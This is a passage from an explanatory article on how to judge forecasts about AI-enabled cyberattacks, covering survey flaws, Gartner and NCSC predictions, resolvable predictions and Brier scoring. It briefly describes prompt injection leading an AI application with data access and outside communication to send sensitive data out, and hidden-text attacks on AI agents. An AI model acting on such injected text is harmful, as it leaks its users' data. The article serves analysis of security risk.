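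Netacea prints the wording of several questions, but not this one. On another question, all 440 businesses said that AI had improved their web security, although "no" was an option. Some may have agreed with whatever the questionnaire suggested, as careless respondents in opt-in panels tend to do, which would also inflate the 93%.

The question was also about AI-enabled attacks. When asked which attacks AI would power, 48% of respondents chose ransomware, 38% phishing and 34% malware. The 93% figure therefore provides no information about attacks on AI systems, even though it appears at the start of a report on AI security.

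The 93% figure is the share of respondents who expected daily AI attacks, not the probability that those attacks will happen. The survey didn't record how confident respondents were. If every respondent had thought daily attacks 60% likely, all of them could have answered yes, and the headline would have been "100% expect daily AI attacks". The finding describes what respondents believed in 2024, so it stays true even if their expectation turns out to be wrong.

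Later surveys don't show whether the respondents were right. In a 2025 Gartner survey, 62% of organisations reported a deepfake attack, but a single attack was enough to be counted. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), based on more than 1,500 security professionals, reports that 87% were seeing more AI-driven threats, which could mean a rise from one a year to two. Testing the prediction would require businesses to record each day whether an AI-enabled attack had reached them, and they often can't tell.

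### Forecasts that are still open

In February 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027, improper use of generative AI across borders would cause more than 40% of AI-related data breaches. For example, an employee might paste customer details into a tool without knowing that it runs on servers in another country. Most such cases would involve no attacker, so the forecast is mainly about mistakes.

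This prediction will be as hard to check as the 30% forecast, because somebody would have to count the world's AI-related data breaches and assign a cause to each. Many breaches have more than one cause. If an employee sends files to a foreign chatbot and a criminal then breaks into the company that runs it, an investigator could blame either the employee or the criminal.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) instead used terms with defined probabilities in its May 2025 assessment of AI and the cyber threat to 2027. It judged that AI will "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, leading to more frequent and more intense threats. On the standard scale for British intelligence assessments, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%, "likely" means 55% to 75%, and a "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%.

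Readers of the NCSC's assessment therefore know how confident the NCSC is in its prediction. Gartner's 40% is the size of the predicted share, and its announcement gives no probability that the forecast is right, so readers can't tell how confident Gartner is. However, the NCSC doesn't say how much more frequent threats have to become, so almost any increase would fit its prediction. Its judgement also covers AI-enabled attacks on all kinds of targets, so even if it proved correct, that wouldn't show how often attackers target AI systems.

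Several of Gartner's other forecasts depend on totals that nobody is known to count. One, quoted on Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide* page, is that through the end of 2026 at least 80% of "unauthorized AI transactions" will result from violations of company policy rather than malicious attacks. In July 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 most privacy incidents would stem from inferences, such as when AI works out someone's health condition from harmless-looking data. Its analyst Bart Willemsen added that such cases often go undetected, which would make it hard to show that they had become the majority.

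Gartner's forecast from April 2026 is better constructed because it predicts shares of applications and gives starting figures. Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028, 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year, up from 9% in 2025, and that by 2029, 15% would have at least one major incident a year, up from 3%. A company with 40 applications could therefore check whether 10 of them had reached five minor incidents. For the forecast to hold, the share with at least five minor incidents would have to grow by about 41% a year, and the share with a major one by about 50%.

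The announcement doesn't define "minor" or "major", or explain how Gartner arrived at the figures for 2025. The forecast covers accidents as well as attacks, because Gartner expects some incidents to result from ordinary use of the software that connects AI to company data.

### How to score a forecast

A *resolvable prediction* has a date, a defined event and a source that will settle whether it happened. To score it, one also needs a probability. HiddenLayer's "new wave of targeted threats" against agents could be rewritten like this:

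> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, a search of all public GitHub bug reports, proposed changes and comments, using Nakibly and Babo's published method, will find at least 0.6 hidden-text attacks on AI agents per million items. This prediction has a 40% probability.

This covers only a small part of what HiddenLayer had in mind. But if somebody runs the search in January 2028, two people who disagree about the danger of AI agents could agree on who was right.

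The threshold comes from the *base rate*, which is how often the event happened in a comparable earlier period. The 43 attacks Nakibly and Babo counted equal a rate of 0.3 per million items, so the rewritten prediction requires the rate to double. Without other information, a forecaster should expect it to stay near 0.3. Hidden text aimed at AI roughly doubled between June and September 2026, which is a reason to expect a higher rate, but most of it was harmless. The 40% is only an example of a probability someone might reach after weighing this evidence.

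The *Brier score* measures how far a probability was from what happened:

**Brier score = (probability − outcome)²**

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 40% chance that the attack rate would reach 0.6 scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if it does and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

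Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is 40%, a forecaster who says 40% scores 0.24 on average (0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16). One who says 100% scores 0 when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.6. Vendors usually write "will" without a probability, which literally means 100%. If HiddenLayer had meant all six predictions that way and two had failed, its average would be 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% each time.

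One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a careful forecaster can be unlucky. The average score over many forecasts is more informative, but only when compared with the score from predicting the base rates. Without that comparison, a forecaster could look skilled by scoring close to 0 for predicting every year that ransomware attacks will continue.

### When a prediction only has to help with planning

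A defender of these predictions could reply that they are meant to help companies prepare, not to measure anything. Gartner presents its predictions this way, and in March 2026 it recommended that security leaders factor them into their strategies over the next two years. Its June ranking sorted threats by how much good information exists about them, how well organisations can manage them, and whether attackers have the advantage, rather than by how often they occur. The four threats it ranked as most critical were prompt injection, the compromise of AI applications, deepfakes, and attacks through software suppliers.

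This defence works when the right decision is the same across all plausible attack rates. Gartner advises companies to avoid any AI application that can read sensitive data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, because prompt injection could make the application send the data out. That advice follows from how the attack works, so a company that can easily remove one of the three abilities should do so whether 9% or 25% of applications have repeated incidents.

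It works less well for predictions about products. Gartner also forecast that more than half of enterprises would use AI security platforms by 2028. A buyer who gets one because of this prediction helps the forecast come true, but doesn't learn whether the platform prevents enough attacks to be worth its price.

The probability of an incident usually matters when a company is deciding whether to spend money on a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard costs $10,000 a year per application and reliably prevents a major incident that would cost $100,000. It pays for itself only if the yearly chance of such an incident is above 10%. Gartner gives 3% for 2025, which makes the expected loss $3,000, less than the price of the safeguard. It predicts 15% for 2029, which would raise the expected loss to $15,000 and make the safeguard worth buying.
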